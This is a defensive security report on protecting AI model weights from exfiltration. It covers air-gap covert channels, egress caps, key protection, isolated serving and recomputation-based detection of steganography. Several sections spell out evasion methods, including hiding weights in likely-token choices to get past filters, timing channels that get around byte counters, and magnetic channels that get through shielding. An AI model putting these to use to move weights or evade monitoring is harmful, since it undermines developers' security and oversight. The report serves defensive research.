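| A 256-bit encryption key | 4 minutes | 0.3 seconds | 0.06 seconds | Under 0.001 seconds |
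| A page of text (3 KB) | 7 hours | 24 seconds | 6 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| 100 KB of program code | 9 days | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 12.5 GB | 3,200 years | 3 years | 10 months | 4 days |
| 50 GB | 13,000 years | 13 years | 3 years | 15 days |
| 150 GB | 38,000 years | 38 years | 10 years | 46 days |
| 500 GB | 127,000 years | 127 years | 32 years | 5 months |

Stealing 500 GB within a year would require about 127,000 bits per second, and stealing 150 GB would require about 38,000. None of the five channels in the first table comes close to either rate. Even if a model could be shrunk to 12.5 GB, which nobody has shown, the fastest of these channels would need most of a year to transmit it.

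BitJabber is the exception, because at its reported rate a single computer could send out a compressed frontier model in a few weeks or months. The size of the weights is therefore not a sufficient defence against it, and stopping it depends mainly on the building's shielding and the difficulty of keeping a receiver close by.

### What the attacker already needs

All of these channels need malware already running inside the isolated network, and to steal weights, that malware must be able to read them. SPECTER's transmitter also needs administrator rights. A covert channel handles only the last step of the theft, so the attacker must complete the earlier steps by the means that Stuxnet and its successors used.

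The attacker also needs a receiver nearby, usually within a few metres. Light travels furthest. According to Guri's review, cameras, including those on drones, can read status lights from tens or even hundreds of metres away if they have a clear view. An employee could also unknowingly carry in a receiver, such as an infected phone or watch. That is a real danger in an office, but phones and watches do not stay in one place for the months it would take to receive a whole model.

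An attacker who can hide a receiver a few metres from the right machine might do better to hide a radio transmitter instead. RAND notes that USB cables with a chip for remote control and communication sell for as little as $180. At 10 million bits per second, an ordinary speed for a radio link, 500 GB would take less than five days to send. Frequent inspections for replaced cables and unknown devices, which RAND calls for weekly at SL5, therefore do more to prevent the theft of whole models than measures against most of the channels above.

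Finally, these are laboratory results. Choi and colleagues tested a few devices in a controlled room, placed their radio antenna against the USB cable, and did not measure error rates or the effect of distance and interference.

Nobody has publicly confirmed a real attack that used such a channel to take data across an air gap. The real air-gap malware in Guri's review spread on USB drives, as did the 17 frameworks ESET analyzed. RAND cites badBIOS, malware that a security researcher reported in 2013, as an example of communication across an air gap, but no independent researcher has confirmed that it existed as described. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. A radio signal leaves no trace on a USB drive or in a network log, so investigators would have to be listening while it was sent. On the other hand, spies had little reason to use slow and awkward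 channels when office staff were already carrying USB drives across the gap.

### Thousands of transmitters at once

An AI data centre contains thousands of computers, and malware might use many of them together. If 1,000 machines each sent a different part of the weights at 1,000 bits per second, 500 GB would take 46 days, compared with 127 years for one machine. Experiments with one transmitter and one receiver do not show whether this would work.

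The main difficulty is that transmitters within range of the same receiver interfere with one another. The Shannon–Hartley formula gives the highest rate that any channel can carry without errors:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Because of the logarithm, a stronger signal raises the rate only a little, so a much higher rate needs a wider band.

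Ordinary microphones can pick up a band of sound roughly 4,000 Hz wide that is too high for people to hear. With a signal 63 times as strong as the noise, which is generous for a noisy room, Shannon's capacity formula gives at most 24,000 bits per second. At that rate, one microphone would need more than five years to receive 500 GB. Adding more sending computers wouldn't help, because they would all share the same band. To receive the weights faster, the thief would have to spread many microphones around the hall.

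Radio has far more bandwidth, so the fast channels use it. But servers in a cluster are usually identical, so their memory would emit at nearly the same frequencies, and a receiver might struggle to separate one machine's signal from its neighbours'. The thief could have the machines transmit in turn, but the total rate would then be that of a single machine.

Light is the best candidate for sending data in parallel, because a camera can record many lights separately. *xLED* (2017) showed that malware can send data through the status lights of network routers, and a row of server racks has thousands of similar lights. An ordinary camera recording 60 frames per second can read at most about 60 bits per second from each light. With a clear view of 1,000 lights, it could collect up to 60,000 bits per second, enough to receive 150 GB in under eight months. The malware would have to control all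 those machines, and the camera would have to stay in place with a clear view the whole time.

Guri's review describes AIR-Jumper, an experiment that used security cameras and their infrared lights to send data both ways across an air gap. A data centre that connects its cameras to an outside monitoring company would give a thief a receiver already installed on site. Operators can prevent this cheaply by covering or disconnecting the status lights and keeping the camera network inside the isolated boundary.

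### Noise and shielding

Noise in a data centre partly helps the defender. Thousands of fans would drown out most of the sound channels, and heat from neighbouring machines would disturb thermal signals, which already take an hour to carry a few bits. But noise also makes covert signals harder to detect. According to Guri's review, detection equipment gives many false alarms because ordinary computers and screens constantly emit radio waves. Malware with high privileges can also bypass software that looks for suspicious behaviour on the computer.

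Shielding is more dependable. A Faraday cage, an enclosure of conducting metal, blocks most radio waves, so a well-built shielded hall should stop signals like those of *RAMBO* and BitJabber, as well as signals from a hidden transmitter. Cables that pass through the shield, including power cables, need filters, or a PowerHammer signal could leave along them. RAND's SL4 requires protection against only the simplest attacks that use emissions, while SL5 requires the same level of protection as government rooms for top-secret material.

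Slowly changing magnetic fields can pass through a Faraday cage. *ODINI* (2018) sent data this way from desktop computers and a server, and reached 1 bit per second at up to a metre, with at most 10 per cent of the bits wrong. *MAGNETO* (2018) used a smartphone's magnetic sensor as the receiver and reached 5 bits per second without errors, but only within 3 cm. At 12.5 cm, 20 per cent of the bits were wrong even at 1 bit per second.

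These magnetic channels get through the shield because they use low frequencies, which leave little bandwidth for data. The channel in *ODINI* had about 50 Hz of bandwidth and a theoretical limit of 300 bits per second at the shortest distance. At that limit, 500 GB would take more than 400 years to send. Shielding stops the channels that might be fast enough to leak a whole model, and the weights are far too large to send through the magnetic channels that remain. A 256-bit key, however, would leak in about four minutes at *ODINI*'s measured rate.

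### Stealing the key instead

RAND reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak a whole model through a side channel, because the weights are large and the channels are slow, but that an attacker could use one to steal a key that decrypts the weights or gives access to them. Side channels were among the attack methods on which RAND's interviewees disagreed most. RAND also cites researchers who used $3,000 worth of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room.

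The same reasoning applies to covert channels, and their inventors mostly agree. *POWER-SUPPLaY*, *MAGNETO* and SPECTER all name keys and passwords as suitable targets. These researchers have reason to stress how much their channels can do, so their modest claims about volume are fairly good evidence that the channels can't carry much data.

A stolen key is useful only if the thief can also reach what it protects. On a strictly isolated network, a password for the server that holds the weights helps only somebody who is already inside. The danger is greatest where encrypted weights travel outside the building. If a developer sends its model between two data centres over an encrypted line, a state that taps the line can record all the traffic at full speed. It cannot read the recording without the key, but malware inside could send out the key over a covert channel in minutes or hours. The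 covert channel would have to carry only 256 bits, because the weights themselves would leave by an approved route.

The SL5 standard requires two encryptors from different suppliers, which helps because an attacker has to get at the keys inside two different devices. The keys total 512 bits, so the second encryptor adds almost nothing to the transfer time.

### Protecting keys and short secrets

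Malware can send out only what it can read, so the best protection is to keep keys where no ordinary program can read them. RAND's SL4 design generates the key for the weights inside a protected part of the chip and keeps it there. Only approved code can run in that part, and it may output the model's answers but not the weights or the key. Encryptors and hardware security modules work on the same principle. Malware on a neighbouring machine might still get such a device to decrypt something, but the thief would then have to move the decrypted weights out of the building, and their size would again be an obstacle.

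Frequent key changes limit how much one stolen key can open. They do not stop malware that can read each new key, because even a channel carrying 1 bit per second can send more than 300 keys a day. Developers should assume that an encrypted copy outside the boundary is only as safe as its key, and control such copies almost as strictly as unencrypted ones.

RAND's SL5 goes further and forbids any second way of recovering a key. This removes the emergency copies that attackers might find easier to reach, but if staff lose the password or security key, the data are gone for good. A developer would therefore need other isolated copies of the weights under separate keys.

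The remaining measures make reception harder. RAND's SL4 keeps phones, laptops and USB sticks away from the machines that hold weights, and bars those machines from sharing a room with untrusted devices or being visible through a window. Guri's review recommends the military practice of red-black separation, which keeps equipment that handles secrets apart from equipment that does not. The rules also need to cover smartwatches and forbid charging phones from computers inside the boundary.

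Short design secrets are harder to protect than keys. A description of a model's architecture or the settings of a training run may fit on a few pages, which the channel in *RAMBO* could send in a minute or two. Researchers have to read this material, so a developer cannot lock it inside a chip as it can a key. RAND points out that an engineer can also memorize a model's architecture and leave with it.

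## How do limits on outgoing data work, and how much time do they buy?

A frontier model is too large for most covert channels to carry in a useful time. Because of that size, a developer can also slow theft over ordinary network connections by setting a hard limit, called an egress cap, on how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights. Even a thief who has taken over every computer inside can send data out only as fast as the cap allows.

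### The formula

time to theft = payload ÷ (egress cap × share of the cap the thief can use)

With a cap of 10 GB a year, stealing a 500 GB copy of the reference model would take 50 years if the thief could use the whole cap. It would take 500 years if the thief had to leave nine-tenths of the cap to normal traffic to avoid attention.

The share of the cap that a thief can use is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, because it depends on how much normal traffic the thief can displace, or hide data in, before anyone notices. A developer should assume the thief can use the whole cap, since the cap matters most when monitoring has already failed.

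10 GB a year averages about 320 bytes, or 2,500 bits, per second, roughly the speed of a telephone modem in the mid-1980s. An office connection of one gigabit per second is about 400,000 times faster.

### From a forum post to a draft standard

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt set out the case for limiting outgoing data in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (February 2024), without claiming to have invented the idea. The proposal relies on model weights being much larger than most other secrets, such as emails or source code. If a data centre could send out only a little more data than its customers' answers require, an attacker might control all its servers and still be unable to remove the weights.

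He guessed there was about a 25 per cent chance that a cap could, fairly cheaply, force thieves to break the data centre's physical security, and about a 60 per cent chance that restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees. He says he is not a security expert and wrote the post in about four hours.

Greenblatt's argument compares the size of a model with the amount of text it generates. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. He expected a company's best model to generate at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens as it was trained on, and perhaps far fewer, because a company with more usage than that would gain by training a better model. If a model generates as many tokens as it was trained on, its output at 2 bytes per token takes up 40 bytes per parameter, which is 80 times the size of a 4-bit copy of the weights.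 For a public service, the cap on outgoing data would have to be far larger than the model unless the developer compressed the text. At Greenblatt's optimistic figure of 0.1 bits per token, the 20 tokens would take up 2 bits, half the size of a 4-bit weight.

RAND's report, published a few months later, applied caps to a developer's own staff. One of its options for SL3 lets authorised staff freely upload data and run any code on a server that holds the weights, but allows the server to return only a small amount of output, for example less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights per year. SL4 extends the limit to every continuous connection between the protected area and the outside world and enforces it in hardware, with 5 per cent a year as an example. RAND said that setting the threshold accurately would take more research.

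Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes controls that restrict the rate of outgoing traffic and block suspicious flows when bandwidth use looks unusual. (ASL-3 is the third of the company's safety levels.) Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough, over time, to make stealing the weights before detection very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low. The company's accompanying report described the security measures, including these controls, as protection against non-state attackers. Anthropic also reported that setting the limits had the side benefit of forcing it to learn how data was leaving its systems.

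The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart et al., 2026) formally requires a physical limit on the bandwidth leaving each Weight Enclave, which must hold even if nobody detects the theft. This adds to NIST control SC-7(10), which requires organisations to prevent data from being smuggled out and to test their defences regularly. The standard sets no figure and leaves each organisation to choose one according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects. It states that the control depends on the model being much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. Where this is not true, a developer needs other controls.

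### RAND's numbers applied to the reference model

The table applies four caps to four payloads, assuming the thief can use the whole cap. The payloads range from a 4-bit copy of the reference model down to 12.5 GB, which nobody has shown to be enough.

| Cap | Data per year | 500 GB | 144 GB | 50 GB | 12.5 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 143 years | 41 years | 14 years | 3.6 years |
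| 1% of a 1 TB model per year | 10 GB | 50 years | 14 years | 5 years | 15 months |
| 5% of the 2 TB reference model per year | 100 GB | 5 years | 17 months | 6 months | 6 weeks |
| 1 GB a month for each of 50 accounts | 600 GB | 10 months | 3 months | 1 month | 8 days |

The first row comes from RAND's example of a server that returns at most 400 KB an hour, or 111 bytes (nearly 900 bits) per second. RAND estimates that a researcher cannot read more than about 100 bits per second, so this limit would be enough for about nine people reading continuously. The limit also fits RAND's 1 per cent rule, since it allows 3.5 GB a year, about a third of 1 per cent of a 1 TB model.

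RAND's monthly quotas fit the 1 per cent rule less well. RAND suggests allowing each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month, with a hard limit on the number of accounts, for example 50. One dishonest researcher would need almost 42 years to remove 500 GB. But an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take 600 GB in a year, which is more than a 4-bit copy of the reference model and 60 times what the rule allows for a 1 TB model. The quotas guard against a single insider, but a state that had infected the network might control more than one account.

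The server therefore needs a total limit as well as a limit for each researcher. If 50 researchers shared 10 GB a year, each would have about 17 MB a month, enough for nearly three million words of plain text.

A percentage limit is also ambiguous unless it specifies the model size. One per cent of the reference model is 20 GB at 16 bits per parameter, 5 GB at 4 bits, and 0.5 GB if the developer follows RAND's advice to assume a tenth of the 4-bit size. A clearer method is to decide how many years the weights must stay safe and divide the payload by that number. A developer that plans for a 50 GB payload and wants ten years of protection needs a cap of 5 GB a year.

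### Why the cap has to be in hardware

An intruder with full control of a computer can change any limit the computer enforces on itself and make its monitoring software report normal traffic. Stuxnet did something similar when it hid its changes to a controller's program by showing engineers the original. The limit therefore has to be in the cable itself or in a separate device that nobody can reprogram from inside the network.

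RAND suggests using cables with limited bandwidth, but even the slow cables used in early office networks could carry a 500 GB copy of the weights out within days. A developer would need a link built to run at modem speed, or a simple device that counts the bytes passing through it and blocks further data once they reach a set limit.

A counter suits normal work better, because people send data in bursts. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, build on Greenblatt's proposal, and in the discussion under the post Rinberg mentions a standard method called a token bucket. (These tokens are units of permission to send data, not pieces of text.) The allowance builds up at a steady rate until it reaches a maximum, and each byte sent uses some of it. The most that can leave in any period is

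maximum outflow = size of the bucket + rate × time

With a rate of 10 GB a year and a bucket of 1 GB, a researcher could send a large file all at once, but a thief could take at most 11 GB in the first year.

The device has to count every bit that leaves, including each message's addressing information. In Greenblatt's example, the data centre bundles ten tokens from each of 128 answers into one message. At 0.1 bits per token, the message holds about 128 bits of text, but the standard header on an internet packet is at least 320 bits. Greenblatt therefore proposed a protocol with labels of only 8 or 16 bits. A byte counter misses information that malware encodes in the timing of messages, so the device should send messages at fixed intervals.

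Rinberg finds a cap on outgoing data attractive because reviewers can check it. He estimates that the software for one should take fewer than 200 lines, and a wire with low enough bandwidth needs no software. Firewalls and monitoring systems are far larger, and reviewers can't be confident they have found every flaw in them.

### Where to put it

The boundary has to enclose all the machines that exchange large amounts of data. The thousands of chips training a model constantly exchange results, so a modem-speed limit around each server would stop the training. A limit around the whole data centre doesn't slow the training, but a thief would then share the allowance with everything else in the building, including office systems.

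Thiergart and colleagues put the boundary between these extremes. Only systems that need the weights themselves run inside a Weight Enclave, which has to fit in one building. The cap limits how much data can leave the enclave for the rest of the company's isolated network. That data is still behind the air gap, so a thief would also have to get it out of the isolated network.

RAND's SL4 limit covers the total across all connections, because a cap on one cable doesn't limit what leaves through a forgotten maintenance port. The total also matters when a developer has several copies of a model. If ten enclaves each hold a copy and have a cap of 10 GB a year, a thief who controlled all of them could take a different part of the model from each and collect 100 GB a year.

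Some legitimate transfers, such as sending a finished model to another data centre, are too large for any useful cap. Under the SL5 standard, these travel on encrypted physical media. A 2 TB drive holds as much data as a 10 GB annual cap would allow out in 200 years, so the guards, approvals and encryption protecting the drives have to be as dependable as the cap.

### How leaks add up

RAND gives the example of a function that returns the weight at a position the user specifies. It looks harmless, but anyone who can call it without limit can copy the whole model. A cap prevents this because it limits total output, however harmless each request looks.

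Small leaks also add up faster as usage grows. In a comment on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a reader imagined malware that stole a 0.64 TB model by hiding 128 bytes in each user session. The theft would take 550 months at 10 million sessions a month, but only five and a half months at a billion sessions a month.

A yearly limit on outgoing data resets each January, but a thief keeps whatever has already left, so the relevant measure is total outflow for as long as the weights are worth stealing. Companies often build several releases on one base model, so fragments of an early release may still be useful alongside fragments of a later one. The count should therefore probably run from the base model's first use until it is obsolete. Compression may also improve during that time, which would reduce the amount of data the thief still needs.

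Slow theft gives the defender more chances to notice. Brown and colleagues model this by assuming a fixed probability p of detection each day, so that the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed is

(1 − p)^(number of days)

The model uses a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day. Under the cap of 10 GB a year, a thief who needed only 12.5 GB would take 15 months and have a 63 per cent chance of escaping notice. The chance falls to 16 per cent for 50 GB, which takes five years, and to about 0.5 per cent for 144 GB. The 0.1 per cent figure is an assumption, and the model ignores the possibility that heavier activity is easier to spot.

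Rinberg distinguishes thefts that finish before anyone can react, thefts that take days or weeks, and thefts so slow that the model is out of date by the end. He expects a cap on a public service to slow the fastest thefts to days or weeks, and relies on monitoring to catch them in that time. A much stricter cap, like RAND's 1 per cent, could make stealing a large model pointless even without monitoring.

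### Keeping the volume down

At 2 bytes per token, a cap of 10 GB a year allows the whole enclave to send out about 160 tokens per second. Greenblatt noted that o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, generated 220 tokens per second, so one such model writing continuously would exceed the cap. Under this cap, an AI developer that wants thousands of AI researchers working inside must discard or shrink nearly everything they write before it crosses the boundary.

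Much of this text does not need to leave the enclave. Reasoning models write long passages of working before they answer, and the SL5 standard suggests removing these passages inside the enclave. It also suggests combining results, for example by sending out a table of scores instead of every test transcript. The most capable model could also write only a short plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside the enclave would carry out in detail. Systems that need large amounts of data from the model can move inside the enclave so that their traffic doesn't count against the cap, but each one puts more software close to the weights.

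For models that produce pictures or speech, Brown and colleagues suggest that the servers holding the language model send out only text, which other servers would turn into images or sound. This limits the thief to the small text flow, but the image and speech models would still need their own protection.

Developers can also compress the text that has to leave. Language models are good at this because they predict the next token. The sender and the receiver run the same small model, and the sender transmits only enough information to correct the model's predictions. An early experiment that Fabien Roger ran for Greenblatt's post compressed the output of small models to below 1 bit per token, but the results suggested that this method alone was unlikely to reach 0.1.

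Rinberg and colleagues tested compression on real chatbot conversations. A small model reduced the text to 18 per cent of its original size, and versions adapted to particular topics halved that. They estimated, very roughly, that OpenAI sends out 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB, so stealing the model would take one day under a cap equal to that traffic. Compressing the text would allow a lower cap, extending the theft to five days with the small model and ten with the adapted versions. Under the lowest cap, a thief who needed only 144 to 500 GB of the model would get it in one and a half to five days.

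The most extreme method from Rinberg and colleagues sends about ten bits per answer. A small model outside the network drafts a solution and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it. The large model inside answers each question with one bit, and the small model uses the answers to revise its draft. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because the large model can reproduce them. If the method worked every time, stealing the 1 TB model would take about 250 days. But it closed only 7 to 38 per cent of the gap between the two models on the harder tests, and the researchers say it is not ready for use.

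### Do caps work without harming legitimate use?

RAND's report describes a "heated debate" among its interviewees about limiting output from systems with access to the weights. Some called such limits "incredibly useful" for prevention and thought developers could introduce them without significantly restricting legitimate work. Others thought they would not work and would severely harm legitimate work. RAND did not record the interviewees' detailed reasons, but each side could draw arguments from the published proposals.

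How restrictive a quota is depends on who uses the output. A researcher reading text could hardly exhaust 1 GB a month, which is about 170 million words, but software uses far more. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, often save the numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. In a model with 60 layers that each pass on 7,000 numbers per token, at 2 bytes per number, this comes to 840 KB per token, so a 1 GB quota would cover less than two pages of text. RAND points out that popular software for debugging and interpretability research gives its users full access to the weights and so meets none of RAND's three SL3 options.

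The sceptics are therefore right about the burden if staff go on working as they do now. The burden is much smaller if the analysis runs inside the boundary and only its conclusions leave, but developers would have to rebuild their tools. RAND also expected that more work would be needed to keep researchers from using up their quotas by accident.

The sceptics' best argument against the effectiveness of these limits is that smaller models take less time to steal. Greenblatt later wrote that his proposal looked somewhat less compelling because companies had begun to favour smaller models. He guessed, with very low confidence, that o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters, which would take up 50 GB at 4 bits. A 10 GB cap would protect a model of that size for five years, compared with 50 for the reference model. He thought this was partly offset because reasoning text is not sent out. RAND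 accepts that the approach may become unworkable if much smaller models become dangerous.

A thief might also use the victim's own chips to train a small imitation of the large model, then steal the imitation. Greenblatt thinks this would be hard to hide because it would occupy many chips for a long time.

Some valuable files are already small. Rinberg and colleagues discuss LoRAs, small sets of extra weights that adapt a large model to a particular task, which are roughly 10 to 200 MB. A 100 MB LoRA would pass through a 10 GB cap in under four days, and encryption keys and descriptions of a model's architecture would pass in seconds or minutes. A cap also doesn't stop an intruder from running the model inside the data centre for unmonitored work, which Greenblatt considers less bad than theft but still a huge problem.

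The case for caps is stronger for a very large model whose output people read, because the calculated delay holds even if the attacker controls every computer inside the boundary. Unlike most other defences in RAND's list, a cap does not depend on finding flaws before the attacker does. For a popular public service, the cap has to be so much higher that it delays theft by days at most if the attacker uses proven compression, and the developer needs a security team that can find the theft and cut the connection within that time.

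## Can customers be served from weights kept in isolation?

A public AI service has to receive questions and send answers, so the computers that run it cannot be air-gapped in the strict sense. RAND exempts them from its SL5 isolation for now. The draft SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, covers development, training and a company's internal use of its models, but not service to customers, and it forbids any connection to outside networks. It marks NIST's requirement on separating publicly accessible systems as not applicable because the network has none.

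A company that wants to isolate its weights and still serve customers could isolate only its unreleased models, connect customers through a narrow gateway, or install copies of the weights inside customers' own isolated networks.

### Isolating only the unreleased models

The easiest option is to sell access only to weaker models, which the SL5 standard already allows. Each organisation decides which models are capable enough to need SL5 protection, and less risky ones can run outside the Weight Enclaves. A company could serve a weaker model from ordinary data centres and keep its strongest one for its own research.

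Isolation protects a model only until the company releases it. Copies then move to internet-facing servers, where a patient thief can steal them. The delay still helps, because stolen weights lose value as newer models appear. It helps less when the unreleased model and the released one share a base model, because a thief who steals the released one then has much of the other as well.

Keeping weights in isolation works well only for models that a company never intends to sell. Thiergart and colleagues predict that AI systems will earn more from internal research than from customers. If they are wrong, the best models will keep moving out of isolation soon after training.

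### Serving through a narrow gateway

To serve customers from isolated weights, a developer can keep the servers that hold them in a closed zone and use a single controlled device to pass questions in and answers out. The device can block everything except text in a fixed format, count the bytes and keep a log. RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) requires specialised hardware on every external interface. SL5 adds that the model should take a constant time to answer, so that an intruder cannot signal through delays.

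A network that serves customers through a gateway is not air-gapped, because anyone with an account can send input to software that runs next to the weights. RAND's warning about internet-connected systems therefore applies, and the developer has to plan for an attacker who already controls the servers.

Better chips could limit what that attacker can read. They would use confidential computing, which Anthropic, following an industry consortium, defines as protecting data in use inside a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". RAND's SL4 design relies on this technology and keeps the key to the weights inside a protected part of the chip. The chip can also prove to an outsider which code it is running. RAND's interviewees disagreed about much at the higher security levels but overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not ready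 for commercial service in mid-2024. SecurityWeek, covering RAND's report that year, listed hardware that never lets decrypted weights out among the measures that could take five years.

In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in this protection. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, it depends partly on the server's main processor, and chip makers' security guarantees generally exclude physical attacks. Current chips also don't stop an attacker from combining individually approved operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does not require trusting the server's main processor. Another approach is to allow only a fixed set of operations that engineers have checked in combination. Chip makers need years to add such features, so developers have to ask for them early.

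Even good hardware would have to release the model's answers. If malicious code gets into the approved software, it can send the weights out through those answers.

### Copies in customers' isolated clouds

Some customers will not send their data to a public service. Amazon and Microsoft run separate cloud regions for US classified work, with no connection to the public internet. In 2024, Microsoft announced that it had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. Users reach such a model from terminals on the same government network, and their questions and the answers stay there. New versions of the model have to come in by controlled transfer.

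These clouds are mainly meant to protect the customer's data. Viggh and Tsagaratos argue for air-gapped AI for this reason, citing the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT and laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, that restrict where organisations may send personal data.

The customer's air gap also gives the developer's weights some protection. Outsiders cannot open an account, and any data hidden in the model's answers would have to cross the gap. But the developer now has another copy in a building it does not control, where it cannot watch the queries or read the logs. RAND warns that a less secure extra copy can undo good security everywhere else. Some of its experts insisted that weights are not secure unless the number of people with access is in the low tens, which is hard to achieve if every customer site has its own administrators.

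How much this matters depends on the customer. An intelligence agency probably guards its buildings at least as well as an AI company does, but a bank or hospital with a private installation may not. Confidential computing would be especially useful here, because one organisation owns the model and another operates the machines. Nobody can install a separate frontier model for each of a hundred million users, so a public service has to rely on some form of gateway.

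### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

A language model generates text by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one at random according to those probabilities. Often two tokens, such as "big" and "large", are about equally likely. An attacker who controls the server can send out the weights as bits by making the model write "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. The answer still reads normally, but an accomplice who asked the question can decode the bits. This form of steganography steals the actual weights, unlike training an imitation on the model's answers, which requires no break-in.

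The accomplice has to know roughly which tokens the model gave a high probability. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, suggest two ways to learn this. The thief might already have stolen a smaller model from the same company, or train an imitation on a narrow set of questions and then ask only those.

Software that inspects the answers will catch crude attempts to hide weight data in them. A simple rule can flag long strings of digits, and a second language model can flag text to which it assigns low probability. An attacker who only swaps one likely word for another gets past both. Cryptographers proved in 2002 that if standard cryptography is sound, some hiding scheme can evade any practical filter of this kind, although the scheme may be too slow to use.

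### How long the theft would take

Brown and colleagues estimate the time with a short formula:

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

The values below are their assumptions for a model like GPT-4.

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| T | Days needed to move the whole model | Result |
| M | Size of the model in bits | 28.8 trillion (1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits) |
| c | Compressed size as a fraction of the original | 1/32 |
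| E | Bits the service sends to each account per day | 240,000 (ten pages of text) |
| N | Accounts the thief uses each day | Up to 200,000 |
| s | Share of those bits that can carry hidden data | Up to 0.1 |

With these values, the compressed model is 900 billion bits, or about 113 GB. The accounts together receive 48 billion bits a day, of which 4.8 billion can be stolen data, so the theft takes 188 days. Without compression it would take 16 years.

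Pictures, speech and video greatly shorten the time because they give the thief far more bits to hide data in. The last column applies the same formula to a 500 GB copy of the reference model.

| What each account receives per day | GPT-4-like model, uncompressed (3.6 TB) | Same model, compressed (113 GB) | Reference model at 4 bits (500 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 188 days | 2.3 years |
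| Text and one image | 118 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours | 20 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes | 31 minutes |

Brown and colleagues conclude that compression cuts the time needed for the theft from months to days, which matches the row with one image. The compressed column is optimistic for the thief, because a ratio of 1/32 means half a bit per parameter, and the only tests of repaired models at about that level of compression used very small models.

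Other assumptions could be wrong in either direction. The value of s comes from work on hiding data in text, where up to five bits could be hidden per word, about a tenth of the word's size. Brown and colleagues use the same tenth for images and sound, though the true share might be higher. The 200,000 accounts are 0.2 per cent of an assumed 100 million daily users, and the researchers expect a larger share to attract attention. Running that many fake accounts would be much harder if the company checked its customers' identities.

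Ten pages a day looks like too low an estimate for some customers. A customer who connects the service to a program could plausibly receive a thousand pages a day, and 200,000 such accounts would shorten the 188 days to less than two.

A developer can lower E by letting only text leave the servers that hold the weights, and can lower N by verifying customers. To lower s, it has to make hidden messages harder to write.

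### Recomputing the answers

The thief hides data by choosing among likely tokens, and a developer can remove most of that freedom to choose. The random numbers used to pick each token come from a short starting number called a seed, so the same model, question and seed should always produce the same next token. If the server sent a different one, either tiny differences in calculation changed the result or somebody interfered.

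In Rinberg and colleagues' defence, the machine that passes messages between customers and the model logs every question, answer, seed and model version. A separate verification server, with its own trusted copy of the model, recomputes a random sample of the logged answers, and the security team investigates any large differences. The server can check a finished answer in a single pass, which uses the hardware about three to five times as efficiently as generating the answer did.

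The sample can be small. If one answer in a hundred carries hidden data, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one such answer, and a sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least a hundred.

The verification server can be almost air-gapped because it only needs to receive logs and return verdicts. It holds another copy of the weights, but its limit on outgoing data can be far stricter than any limit on the public service.

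The main technical difficulty is that an honest server can produce different outputs from the same input. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of addition, which changes with how busy the machine is. In the researchers' tests, about 2 per cent of tokens fell at points where such small differences could change the choice. The verifier therefore can't treat every mismatch as theft. It estimates how likely ordinary noise was to produce each token and labels the token "safe" if that likelihood is high enough. It labels the rest "suspicious" if they were among the model's few most likely choices and "dangerous" if they were not.

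These labels limit how much data a thief can hide. If the cut-off is the eight most likely tokens, a suspicious token is one of only eight options and can carry at most three bits, compared with about 17 bits for a free choice from a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 real chatbot prompts. For the largest, Qwen3-30B, they found that a thief who wanted to stay unnoticed could use less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing information to carry stolen weights, which makes the theft at least 200 times slower. A theft that would otherwise take two days would take more than a year.

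The time needed to steal the weights depends on the size of the copy. With a 1 TB model and 1,000 GB of outgoing text a day, the same rough figures as in Rinberg's work on text compression, verification would stretch a one-day theft to over 200 days. At the same rate, a 500 GB copy would take 100 days and a 150 GB copy 30. The 1,000 GB figure is illustrative, and the calculation makes the very generous assumption that the thief can read and use every answer the company sends to anyone.

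The false-alarm rate is less clear. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻² (one in a hundred), but the list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent (one in ten thousand). If false alarms were independent, an honest answer of 500 tokens would have about a 5 per cent chance of at least one at the lower rate, and almost every such answer would have one at the higher rate.

The defence also works only if the log is complete, the attacker cannot predict which answers the verifier will check, and the verification server stays uncorrupted. The random numbers must come from a trusted source, because an attacker who can choose them could encode a message in them and the recomputed answer would still match. Many services also speed up text generation with a small "draft" model, and some versions of this technique accept a wider range of tokens, which would give an attacker more room to hide stolen data.

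### Weak evidence from many answers

Rinberg and colleagues judged single tokens and left each company to decide how to combine the results. A patient thief can exploit this by deviating so rarely that no single answer looks odd. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) is a follow-up that presents a method for adding up evidence across answers. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the 2025 paper with Rinberg.

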